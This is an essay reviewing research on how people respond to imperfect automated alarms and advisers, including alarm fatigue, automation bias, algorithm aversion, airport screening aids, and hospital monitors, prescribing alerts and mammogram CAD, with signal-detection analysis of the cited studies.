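The volunteers were also probably no better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones. Someone who answers "flowing" whenever they are unsure will be right about most flowing vessels and wrong about many stalled ones, even if they can recognize both equally well. In signal detection terms, the volunteers' threshold for "stalled" was too high for a set of videos in which half the vessels were stalled. With a neutral threshold and the same ability to tell the two apart, they would have classified 66% or 67% of each kind correctly.

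The volunteers probably brought this threshold from the game. Stall Catchers normally shows four flowing vessels for every stalled one, so a player who is unsure should usually answer "flowing". The 20 practice videos were partly meant to change this habit, but they may have been too few for people who had played for months. If so, researchers could have corrected the problem without changing the assistant, by reminding volunteers that half of the vessels were stalled.

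With the game's normal mix of videos, the assistants would also no longer be equally accurate. If only 20% of vessels are stalled, an assistant that correctly identifies 95% of stalled vessels and 55% of flowing ones is right 63% of the time, with a PPV of about 35%. With these rates reversed, an assistant is right 87% of the time, with a PPV of about 73%. The two have equal accuracy only when stalled and flowing vessels are equally common. For the real game, a designer would have to decide whether catching more stalls was worth a large loss of accuracy.

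Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity (d′). The two lopsided assistants had a d′ of about 1.77, while the balanced one had a d′ of only 1.35, which might partly explain why so few middling performers beat the balanced assistant. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment on finding underwater mines that avoided this problem. Its automated aid classified about 83% of images correctly and had a d′ of about 2 at both settings. One setting gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images, and the other gave 12 and 5. But holding both accuracy and d′ constant can leave a smaller effect to find. The PPVs here were 87% and 79%, so close that even an ideal user would not behave very differently at the two settings.

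A real AI system's errors might also be harder to match to people's strengths. Inkpen and colleagues simulated their assistant to control its errors exactly. They point out that AI models often learn from labels that people supplied, and so tend to approximate those people's judgements. A model that learned from Stall Catchers players might share their tendency to answer "flowing". Lowering its threshold would make it report more stalls, but it might still miss the faint ones that the players miss.

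### Did people notice which errors their adviser made?

After the final stage, 21 of the 33 volunteers who had a lopsided assistant and answered the question thought it was equally likely to be wrong about flowing and stalled vessels. Nine correctly identified which type it was more likely to get wrong, and three chose the other type. By then they had seen 40 videos with feedback, in which the false-positive-prone assistant was wrong nine times about flowing vessels and once about a stalled one.

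The volunteers' behaviour changed so little with the PPV and NPV that they may not have learned them, even as a pattern they could act on without being able to describe. They had few chances to learn, since with the false-positive-prone assistant they received only 12 recommendations of "flowing" with feedback, and they also had to watch and judge each video themselves. Dixon's students knew in advance which error their alarm would make, and encountered it far more often.

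The volunteers also rated the three versions' performance almost the same on a five-point scale, giving the false-positive-prone version 3.29, the balanced one 3.35 and the miss-prone one 3.31. Inkpen and colleagues adapted these questions from the scheduling experiment, where the ratings had differed a lot. A likely reason for the difference is that anyone can read an email and see whether it asks for a meeting, whereas the volunteers often couldn't tell whether they or the assistant had made the mistake. Ratings of all three versions were much lower, at around 2.4 or 2.5, just after the stage with feedback. They rose once people were no longer told the answers, although the assistant was no more accurate.

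*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, a 2026 study of automated decision support, separates this into sensitivity, or how well people's estimates follow changes in a system's true reliability, and calibration, or how close the estimates are to the true figure. In the scheduling results, both groups of users were badly calibrated, because they estimated the accuracy of a 50% accurate assistant at 58% or 71%. But if they were judging the share of requests it caught, they were still sensitive to a difference that mattered to them.

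Some volunteers in the blood vessel task did treat "stalled" as an alarm and "flowing" as no alarm, even though the assistant gave explicit advice on every video. Five reported that they mainly used the assistant when it recommended "stalled", and went back over the video to find what it had detected. Nobody described checking "flowing" in the same way. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that the game encouraged this by presenting the task as a search for stalls. Whether users think they are looking for something may therefore matter more than whether the system gives alarms or explicit advice.

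### Equal trust, different behaviour

The error balance can affect other things without changing trust. In a 2023 experiment, 50 students looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. They gave a first opinion, saw advice from an automated system and from a supposed human partner, and then gave a final answer. The automated system was wrong in about 31% of trials for everyone. For half of the students, it gave false alarms in 25% of trials and missed mines in about 6%, and for the other half these figures were swapped. The partner's advice also came from the experiment's software, and its errors were split evenly between false alarms and misses.

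Trust in the automated system fell by similar amounts in both groups during the session. The miss-prone system increased students' trust in their partner and, over time, their confidence in themselves. The researchers suggest that students with this system sometimes spotted mines it had missed and gave themselves or their partner the credit. Students with the other system may have taken its false alarms for real mines, since they got no feedback during the main task.

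The change in confidence could affect behaviour even though trust in the system did not differ. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a hypothesis that people follow a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability. If so, a miss-prone adviser could lose influence because its users become more confident in themselves. But the difference in trust in the partner was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the published results cover only questionnaires, so they can't show whether the students followed the two systems differently. Jackson and colleagues did measure behaviour, and found the alarm pattern despite similar trust.

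A study of professional airport screeners gives another reason not to use trust as a substitute for compliance. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, gave screeners a simulated system that marked possible explosives in X-ray images. It correctly marked 12 of 16 bombs and wrongly marked 34 other images, so its PPV was about 26%. The researchers built the bombs into laptops and other devices. Some screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them inside packed bags, where bombs are harder to recognise.

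| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with correct alarms | 58% | 46% |
| Complied with false alarms | 13% | 8% |
| Accepted the system's silence when it missed a bomb | 60% | 82% |

Screeners' trust ratings did not correlate significantly with compliance or reliance. The system had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in both conditions, so error balance can't explain why compliance fell and reliance rose in the harder task.

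The contingent criterion model offers an explanation. With a PPV of 26%, an alarmed image is still more likely to be harmless than not. A screener who can't see much in the image and who treats a missed bomb and a needless search as equally bad should therefore clear it. When the system is silent, the odds favour clearing the image even more strongly. Poorer evidence should reduce compliance and increase reliance, as it did here. But the model doesn't justify treating the two errors as equally bad when a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. Even a screener with no evidence of their own should send an alarmed bag for a search if missing a bomb is more than about three times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

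The researchers call the low compliance a cry-wolf effect. They may be right, but they did not test a version with fewer false alarms. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the system had a PPV of 60% and screeners found at least 90% of the bombs. This would fit the recovery in compliance that the alarm findings predict, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PPV, because the bombs in the later experiment were not inside laptops and trained screeners usually recognise such bombs well.

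### Two kinds of false positive

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) reported that later experiment in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They tested 112 professional screeners and included 99 in the analysis. For every screener, the system marked 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms, so the balance of false positives and misses never changed. The researchers varied where the wrong alarms appeared. In one condition, all the wrong alarms marked harmless bags. In another, they were all "miscues", which marked a harmless part of a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. A third condition mixed the two.

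Screeners missed knives more often when the system gave miscues, by about eight percentage points. Their trust ratings (around 3 on a seven-point scale) and their compliance with correct alarms were almost the same in every condition, so either measure alone would not have revealed the harm. This harm has no direct equivalent in the alarm findings, because the screeners had not learned to ignore the system. A plausible explanation is that the red frame drew attention away from the knife, or led screeners to stop searching once they had dismissed the alarm.

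Screeners complied less with wrong alarms when all of them were miscues. Huegli and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners recognised miscues and adapted to them, but the way they measured compliance provides a simpler explanation. A screener counted as complying only if they both rejected the bag and clicked on the area the system had marked. A screener who noticed the gun and clicked on it instead had correctly stopped the bag, but counted as not complying. The same problem could arise with any recommender that gives a reason for its advice, since a person can accept the advice and reject the reason.

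Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, whatever the screener thinks of the alarm, while screeners keep looking for other weapons. Nobody could then ignore a correct alarm because of earlier false ones. With their system, two in five of these searches would find no explosives. But if the wrong alarms were miscues, a hand search would probably find the gun or knife that the screener had missed.

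## Do people learn to ignore bad advice as they learn to ignore false alarms?

If alarm fatigue carries over to advice, people should follow an adviser less as its errors accumulate, until they ignore even its good advice. The evidence is mixed. In some experiments, people followed advice that contradicted the information in front of them, while in others they neglected an adviser that was better at the task than they were. Only a few experiments tracked how people's behaviour changed as errors accumulated.

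People can ignore an adviser out of fatigue, distrust or reasoned discounting. Fatigue sets in when someone has seen so many messages requiring no action that they stop taking them in. Distrust comes from experience of errors, and it can be unfair, as when someone rejects all of a program's advice because of two memorable mistakes. Reasoned discounting is a decision to give advice little weight because it deserves little.

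A program might comment on 200 cases a day and be right about 80% of them. Removing half of the comments at random would leave their accuracy unchanged, so it should reduce only fatigue. If the designers instead raised the accuracy to 95% and kept all 200 comments, someone who had good reasons for discounting the weaker advice should follow it more as soon as they learned of the change. A distrustful person may take longer, and a tired one may not notice. None of the experiments below varied the number of messages separately from their accuracy, so it is often hard to tell whether fatigue, distrust or reasonable discounting explains the results.

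### Following advice that the evidence contradicts

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots followed the advice, although their cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist.

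Students in Skitka's flight simulation, published in 1999, similarly followed most of the aid's directives that their gauges contradicted, and missed many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

These results show that people can follow bad advice even when better evidence is available. But they are poor tests of whether people tire of bad advice, because an engine fire is a single event and Skitka's students saw only a dozen errors from an aid that was usually right.

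Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows the system without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong kind, the person follows the system despite knowing of evidence against it. The two kinds therefore give people different experiences to learn from.

A person with the weak kind may never discover that the advice was wrong. A clerk who approves 100 recommendations without opening the files won't see that 20 of them were bad, and so has no reason to become more sceptical. Drivers who hear a false collision warning, by contrast, usually look up and see an empty road. In the strong kind, a person notices that a gauge conflicts with the advice, but may conclude that the gauge is faulty or that they have misread it. In both cases, people might keep trusting an adviser after errors that would have made them trust an alarm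 less.

Skitka and colleagues thought that people follow bad advice mostly to save effort, and less because they believe the computer has superior judgement. But in one of their earlier studies, where all the relevant data were easy to see, that belief strongly predicted who followed a recommendation that the data contradicted. Making evidence easy to find may therefore help people who would otherwise not look, but do less for people who think the computer knows better.

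People can also follow bad advice and reject good advice in the same session. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, participants saw an answer from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system answered ten puzzles correctly. Its confidence was appropriate on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), misplaced on seven and medium on the other five.

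Advice with appropriate confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with misplaced confidence raised it by only two. People more readily gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one when the system expressed high confidence than when it expressed low confidence (odds ratios of 0.46 and 0.14). They more readily refused the system's right answers when it expressed low confidence (5.96 on a similar measure, compared with 0.53 for high confidence).

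Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence was misplaced. A simpler explanation is that people followed answers labelled "high" and doubted those labelled "low", which would produce both kinds of error even if no one noticed a problem. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. The results are averaged over the whole session, so they can't show whether people became more sceptical. But people still followed answers labelled "high", even though half of the system's answers were wrong.

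### Giving up on a good adviser

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount, avoid or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it has been shown to outperform human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this tendency in a 2015 paper.

Algorithm aversion resembles the cry-wolf effect, but the two can differ greatly in how justified they are. Someone who ignores an alarm that is false nine times out of ten may be acting sensibly. But someone who rejects an algorithm that is right 80% of the time in favour of their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, will make 30 errors in 100 cases instead of 20. A few visible mistakes might also be enough to cause algorithm aversion, so it is better evidence for distrust than for fatigue.

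The product-sorting experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer shows that people can also underuse a good system without abandoning it. On their own, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. The table shows how they used a better or a worse system, with and without feedback after each decision. The ideal shifts come from the contingent criterion model:

| | Better system, feedback | Better system, no feedback | Worse system, feedback | Worse system, no feedback |
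|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's d′ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Students' d′ with the system | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Shift in threshold after "Sort out" | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift in threshold after "Pass" | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ideal shift after either cue | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trust after use (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

All the students first practised with the system for 80 trials with feedback. Without further feedback, they gave the better system only about half to two-thirds of the weight it deserved, even though they had seen how accurate it was. With continued feedback, they gave it almost the right weight, although their trust in it was no higher. Continued reminders of the system's accuracy seem to have mattered more than having learned it during practice.

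The students with the worse system are more relevant to fatigue. That system gave each student about 60 wrong cues in the main block of 200 products, and their trust in it fell from 2.5 to about 2.3. But they did not go back to working alone, even though their accuracy fell below what they had achieved without help.

The shifts in the table suggest that participants did not simply trust the system too much. On average, they gave its advice roughly the weight it deserved, or less, which should have made them more accurate if the system's errors were independent of theirs. Since their d′ fell instead, they may have looked at the products less carefully once they had help, or followed the system on some products more or less at random.

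These results also count against the hypothesis that people follow a system when they trust it more than themselves. Students' confidence in their unaided decisions did not predict how much they used either system. Initial trust predicted reliance on "Pass" (a correlation of 0.31), but not compliance with "Sort out". Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students treated the work as teamwork and felt that both they and the system should contribute, however good or bad the system was. If so, calling a system an "assistant" rather than an "alarm" could make people less likely to ignore its bad advice.

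### What happens as the errors accumulate

Fatigue is a change in how people respond, so testing for it requires experiments that follow people over time. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, followed 131 people who classified either geometric shapes or images that might be AI-generated. Participants first classified 216 images alone. At least a day later, they classified the same images again with advice from a simulated AI system.

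The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72. A typical participant received about 29 wrong recommendations in the middle 72 images, and about seven in each of the other two sets.

Participants' d′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 during the bad stretch and returned to 2.0 afterwards. If they had learned to ignore the adviser, they should have benefited less from its good advice in the last stretch than in the first, but they did not. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to get better at rejecting wrong advice and end up more accurate than before, which did not happen either.

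Trust followed a different pattern. It did not change noticeably when accuracy first fell to 75%, but it was lower by the end of the 45% block and stayed low after accuracy recovered. Participants' reported use of the advice did recover. They seem to have become warier of the adviser without using it any less.

This is fairly good evidence against lasting fatigue from a short run of errors. But people may have improved at the task with practice, which could have hidden a small drop in their use of the advice. The bad stretch was also only 72 images long. Someone who gets 29 bad recommendations in an hour might respond differently from someone who gets a few every day for a year.

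Peters and Scharlau also tested whether distrust could be useful. They told half of the participants to stay cautious, saying that the AI system's errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones. With this warning, right advice raised d′ by 1.4 instead of 1.5, and the harm from wrong advice barely changed, as one would expect if a warning makes people more doubtful in general but no better at telling which advice to doubt. However, the effect was small and varied between the four versions of the experiment.

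Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found that people followed a flawed aid more as they gained experience with it. Forty-one students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while checking sets of photos and reporting any people in them as threats. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. The aid recommended "danger" or "safe" for each set. Over 100 trials it gave 9 false alarms and 11 misses, so it was right 70% of the time when it recommended "danger" and 84% of the time when it recommended "safe". Students received feedback after every trial.

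| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger" followed without checking | 29% | 54% |
| "Safe" followed without checking | 44% | 65% |
| Students who followed "danger" unchecked over 90% of the time | 4 | 16 |
| Students who did so under 10% of the time | 19 | 15 |
| Students who followed "safe" unchecked over 90% of the time | 8 | 20 |
| Students who did so under 10% of the time | 9 | 6 |
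| Joystick score | 156 | 202 |
| Threat detection score | 102 | 99 |

The number of students who almost always followed the aid without checking rose significantly for both kinds of advice, while the number who almost never did so did not change significantly. Schuler and Yang describe the second group as discarding the aid, but their measure can't establish that, because a student who checked the photos after every "danger" and then reported the real threats would also fall into this group.

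The drift towards blind following may have been sensible. Someone who immediately accepted every recommendation would have earned just under 100 detection points in 25 trials, about what the students averaged. Checking less also gave the students more time for the joystick task, where their scores rose by almost a third, though some of that gain probably came from practice. By the end they had seen the aid fail about 20 times, and they had apparently learned that its failures hurt their scores less than checking did.

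This aid had audible alarms, so it is closer to an alarm than most recommenders are. Even with alarms, then, exposure to errors doesn't always make people ignore a system. But Schuler and Yang tested only one level of accuracy, and at a PPV of 10% the same students might well have learned to ignore the aid.

When an error occurs may matter too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with classifications from a simulated AI system. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the system made one false positive, which was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point.

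Freel and colleagues found that trust depended on when the error occurred and how severe it was, as well as on accuracy. They warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging for a session to end on a good result. But participants rated their trust only once, at the end, and one error in 14 images can't cause fatigue. The experiment is better evidence about distrust, and suggests that two people who have seen equally accurate advisers can form different opinions of them. Freel and colleagues also cite earlier work on robots, in which one team found that late failures damaged trust most and another found that severe early ones did, so there is no simple rule about which errors damage trust most.

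### Seeing that the advice was wrong

People can't learn to discount bad advice if they don't know it was bad. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI system that was wrong about four of the 15 students. Participants did not find out after each case whether they or the system had been right. They agreed with the system 73% of the time, and their stated trust in it was only weakly correlated (0.25) with how often they agreed.

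Committing to an answer before seeing advice does not reliably help people reject bad advice. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who decided first were more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds about 1.6 times as high. An earlier experiment had found that deciding first reduces this error, so the effect probably depends on the task. Deciding first makes a disagreement with the adviser obvious, but people who are unsure may take the disagreement as a sign of their own mistake.

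Showing how a system reached its recommendation can help people tell good advice from bad. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was fully correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. Some participants saw only its final scores for each vehicle. Others also saw which hazards it had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

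When people saw only the final scores, they made worse use of good advice from the 65% recommender than from the 90% one. The detailed display largely removed this difference, but it did not make people trust the weaker recommender more. They rated it 2.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.14 for the better one. People can therefore distrust an adviser and still use its good advice, if they can tell which advice is good. This looks much more like reasoned discounting than fatigue.

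However, to be counted as using the recommender well, participants had to both accept the right vehicle and correctly judge whether the recommender's information was accurate. Some of the apparent underuse may therefore have come from people who accepted good advice but misjudged the information behind it.

The detailed display was less useful against overuse. People with the display rejected 76% of the weaker recommender's wrong plans but only 65% of the better one's. Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the details less closely when the recommender was usually right. That is plausible, but the overall test of whether the display changed the effect of reliability was not significant. Each participant used a recommender of fixed reliability, so the experiment also can't show how someone would adjust if a good recommender became worse.

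### When is it reasonable to ignore an adviser?

An adviser's error rate is not enough to decide whether people should ignore it, because they may be even worse at the task. Suppose an adviser is right with probability a, a person working alone is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the adviser is

a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

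In three of the experiments above, this gives very different results:

| | Adviser's accuracy | Person's accuracy alone | Chance that the adviser is the one who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fregosi and colleagues, logic puzzles | 50% | 26% | 74% |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, better system | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Spillner and colleagues, student outcomes | 73% | 67% | 57% |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, worse system | 70% | 81% | 35% |

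(The 26% comes from a pilot study, and the 81% is what an unbiased person with a d′ of 1.79 would achieve when half of the products are faulty.)

People had the most reason to follow the adviser that was wrong half of the time, because the puzzles were hard and each had five possible answers. They had the least reason to follow the system that was right 70% of the time, because the students could do better on their own. So it may be reasonable to keep following an adviser that is often wrong or to overrule one that is fairly good.

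Most people also know something about how sure they are in a particular case, which the formula leaves out. In Spillner's experiment, participants who disagreed with the system changed their answer only 35% of the time. Since the system had a 57% chance of being right in those cases, keeping an answer they felt sure of was defensible and lost them little on average. To show that people were distrustful or tired, researchers would have to find them rejecting advice they had good reason to accept.

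### Does ignoring the advice save effort?

Someone who ignores an alarm can carry on with what they were doing, but ignoring advice they have asked for usually means doing the whole task themselves. Tiredness could therefore make people quicker to dismiss an alarm but quicker to accept a recommendation. If so, a long day of imperfect advice might produce more automation bias, rather than the cry-wolf effect produced by a long day of false alarms.

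The alarm experiments give this idea some support. In Manzey's chemical plant experiment, extra work discouraged people from checking alarms with a PPV of 10%, and most of them then ignored those alarms. Schuler and Yang's students also had a second task competing for their time, but their "danger" signals had a PPV of 70%, and many came to accept them without checking. Both groups avoided checking, and each moved towards the response that was usually right. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

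By this reasoning, how advice arrives should matter more than whether the system is called an alarm or a recommender. If a program writes a first draft of a decision, the easiest thing to do is accept it, so people are more likely to accept the program's errors than to stop using it. Dismissing advice is easiest when a program interrupts with unrequested suggestions, like the repeated alerts that some clinical software shows to doctors. If people get fatigued by repeated advice at all, it is most likely to happen with these interruptions.

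## In medicine, does the pattern hold from bedside alarms to diagnostic advice?

Hospitals use systems that range from alarms to advisers. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor who orders two drugs that interact badly. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). Newer AI systems suggest a diagnosis or give a risk score.

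The strongest evidence that people ignore the system comes from bedside monitors and prescribing alerts, but it is hard to interpret. In studies of mammograms and AI diagnoses, researchers have more often found that people follow the system when it is wrong.

### Bedside monitors

Most monitor alarms need no response. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false, which gives a PPV of about 11%. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

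Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, tested whether nurses respond more slowly after exposure to nonactionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. An alarm counted as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87.1% of alarms were nonactionable, and on an ordinary ward 99.0% were. About three-quarters of the intensive care alarms were accurate, so most of the nonactionable ones there were closer to what Lees and Lee call unnecessary alarms than to what they call false ones.

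The researchers then measured how long nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm, if no clinician was already in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours:

| | 0–29 earlier alarms | 30–79 earlier alarms | 80 or more earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: alarms analysed | 70 | 122 | 27 |
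| Minutes until nurses had responded to half | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Minutes until nurses had responded to three-quarters | 8.0 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
| Ward: alarms analysed | 159 | 211 | 58 |
| Minutes until nurses had responded to half | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Minutes until nurses had responded to three-quarters | 17.8 | 22.4 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Both changes are in the direction the cry-wolf effect predicts, although the ward nurses seem to have become slower to answer only some alarms.

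Fatigue is only one possible explanation. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may have a condition that the nurse already knows about, or may keep kicking a sensor loose. The nurse may be busy with another patient. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness. They also counted nonactionable alarms without comparing patients who had the same number of alarms but different proportions of actionable ones, so they could not separate the effect of many alarms from the effect of mostly nonactionable ones.

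Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe kind of alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a milder kind. By the study's estimates, an extra 100 alarms per hour would add less than one second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second.

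Responses to severe alarms did not slow, as they should have if frequent alarms simply wore people out. The staff seem to have saved time on the alarms that mattered less. But confirming an alarm doesn't prove that someone assessed the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones. Some of the staff they interviewed also described the cry-wolf effect in almost those words.

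A short delay can be a sensible way to check an alarm. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), so a nurse who waited half a minute would see most of them stop. Waiting like this resembles what happened in the chemical plant experiments, where people checked alarms instead of ignoring them, but it can't explain delays of 16 minutes.

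Some staff go further and switch alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of research on wearable monitors, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting, including alarms that staff ignored or disabled. Staff who have disabled an alarm, unlike those who still hear it, can't notice if it becomes more accurate.

All of this evidence is about responses to signals. None of these studies measured how closely nurses watched a patient while the monitor was silent, so they can't show whether false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

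### Alerts during drug ordering

A prescribing alert is closer to advice, because it identifies a problem with an order and leaves the decision to the doctor. It still interrupts, though, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a range of 49% to 96% for the share that clinicians override by continuing with the order. People often attribute these figures to alert fatigue.

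An override rate can't by itself show alert fatigue. If only one alert in ten calls for a change to the order, a perfectly attentive doctor will override 90% of them. To detect fatigue, researchers need to know whether doctors override alerts they should accept, and whether they do so more often after seeing many alerts.

A 2014 analysis of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues shows how misleading the override rate can be. Clinicians overrode about 77% of alerts about patients' allergies and 78% of alerts about drugs for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. At those rates, clinicians would have wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. Across all types of alert, reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. Even the inappropriate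 overrides were not necessarily caused by fatigue, since a clinician may read an alert carefully and still make the wrong decision.

A falling override rate is equally ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. If the hospital had removed half of its alerts, and pharmacists would have overridden every one of those, the share they accepted would have risen from 7% to 14%. That would account for the whole improvement without anyone paying more attention. Retiring the alerts could still have been worthwhile, because it saved the pharmacists time.

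Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

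Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits did not accept fewer alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had been shown it for the same patient in the same year. They concluded that alert fatigue comes from complex work and uninformative alerts, and found no evidence that workload itself had an effect.

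But both associations could arise even if clinicians responded to useful reminders just as before. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more were added that nobody would accept, and clinicians accepted the others as often as before, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is within the study's confidence interval of 18% to 40%.

The same applies to repeats. If clinicians never accepted repeats and accepted other reminders at a constant rate, raising the share of repeats from 26% to 31% would lower overall acceptance by about 7%. That drop is also within the study's margin of error. The extra reminders may have made clinicians tired of good ones, or the extra reminders may just have been bad. To find out which, researchers would have to show clinicians the same useful alert among different numbers of useless ones.

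After overriding a drug alert, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, but after accepting one, they overrode 58%. This suggests that many had a lasting reason for their first decision. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Habit could produce the same pattern, but either explanation supports Ancker and colleagues' suggestion to remove repeats.

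The evidence on desensitisation is thinner. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders over time, and only one, for flu vaccination in people over 65, showed an early peak followed by a decline. That decline probably occurred because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 German nurses, found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

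A randomised study cited by Ancker and colleagues found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. So people can become less responsive to an alert over time, but this doesn't always happen.

Clinicians can also ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue from alerts so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. If this clinician overrode every alert, a hospital that measured fatigue by overrides would wrongly conclude that the clinician was fatigued.

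### Marks on mammograms

CAD software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. It doesn't interrupt the reader, the expert who interprets the mammogram, because the reader is already examining the image. The marks, called prompts, are meant only to draw attention. The reader decides whether any area is suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe evidence from their own research that CAD reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. These effects could occur even when readers reported distrusting the software, though in principle a reader who ignored every prompt would do as well as one without it.

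In figures the group published in 2013, CAD raised detection of relatively easy cancers by about 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from harmless cases. Among the six best readers, it lowered detection of difficult cancers by about 14.5 points. Six readers are too few to establish the size of the harm, particularly in a reanalysis of existing data, but an average across all 50 would have hidden the drop.

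Alberdi and colleagues propose three mechanisms by which CAD could make readers miss more cancers. They call these conjectures and accept that there may be others.

The first is reduced search, in which the reader examines less of the image. The cause may be ordinary reliance, if the reader has learned that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer. But false prompts can also reduce search by taking up time, because readers want to work out why the software marked each area. In the alarm experiments, false alarms sometimes made people watch more closely during silence. Here, false prompts could make readers look less closely at unmarked areas, even if they trust the software no more than before.

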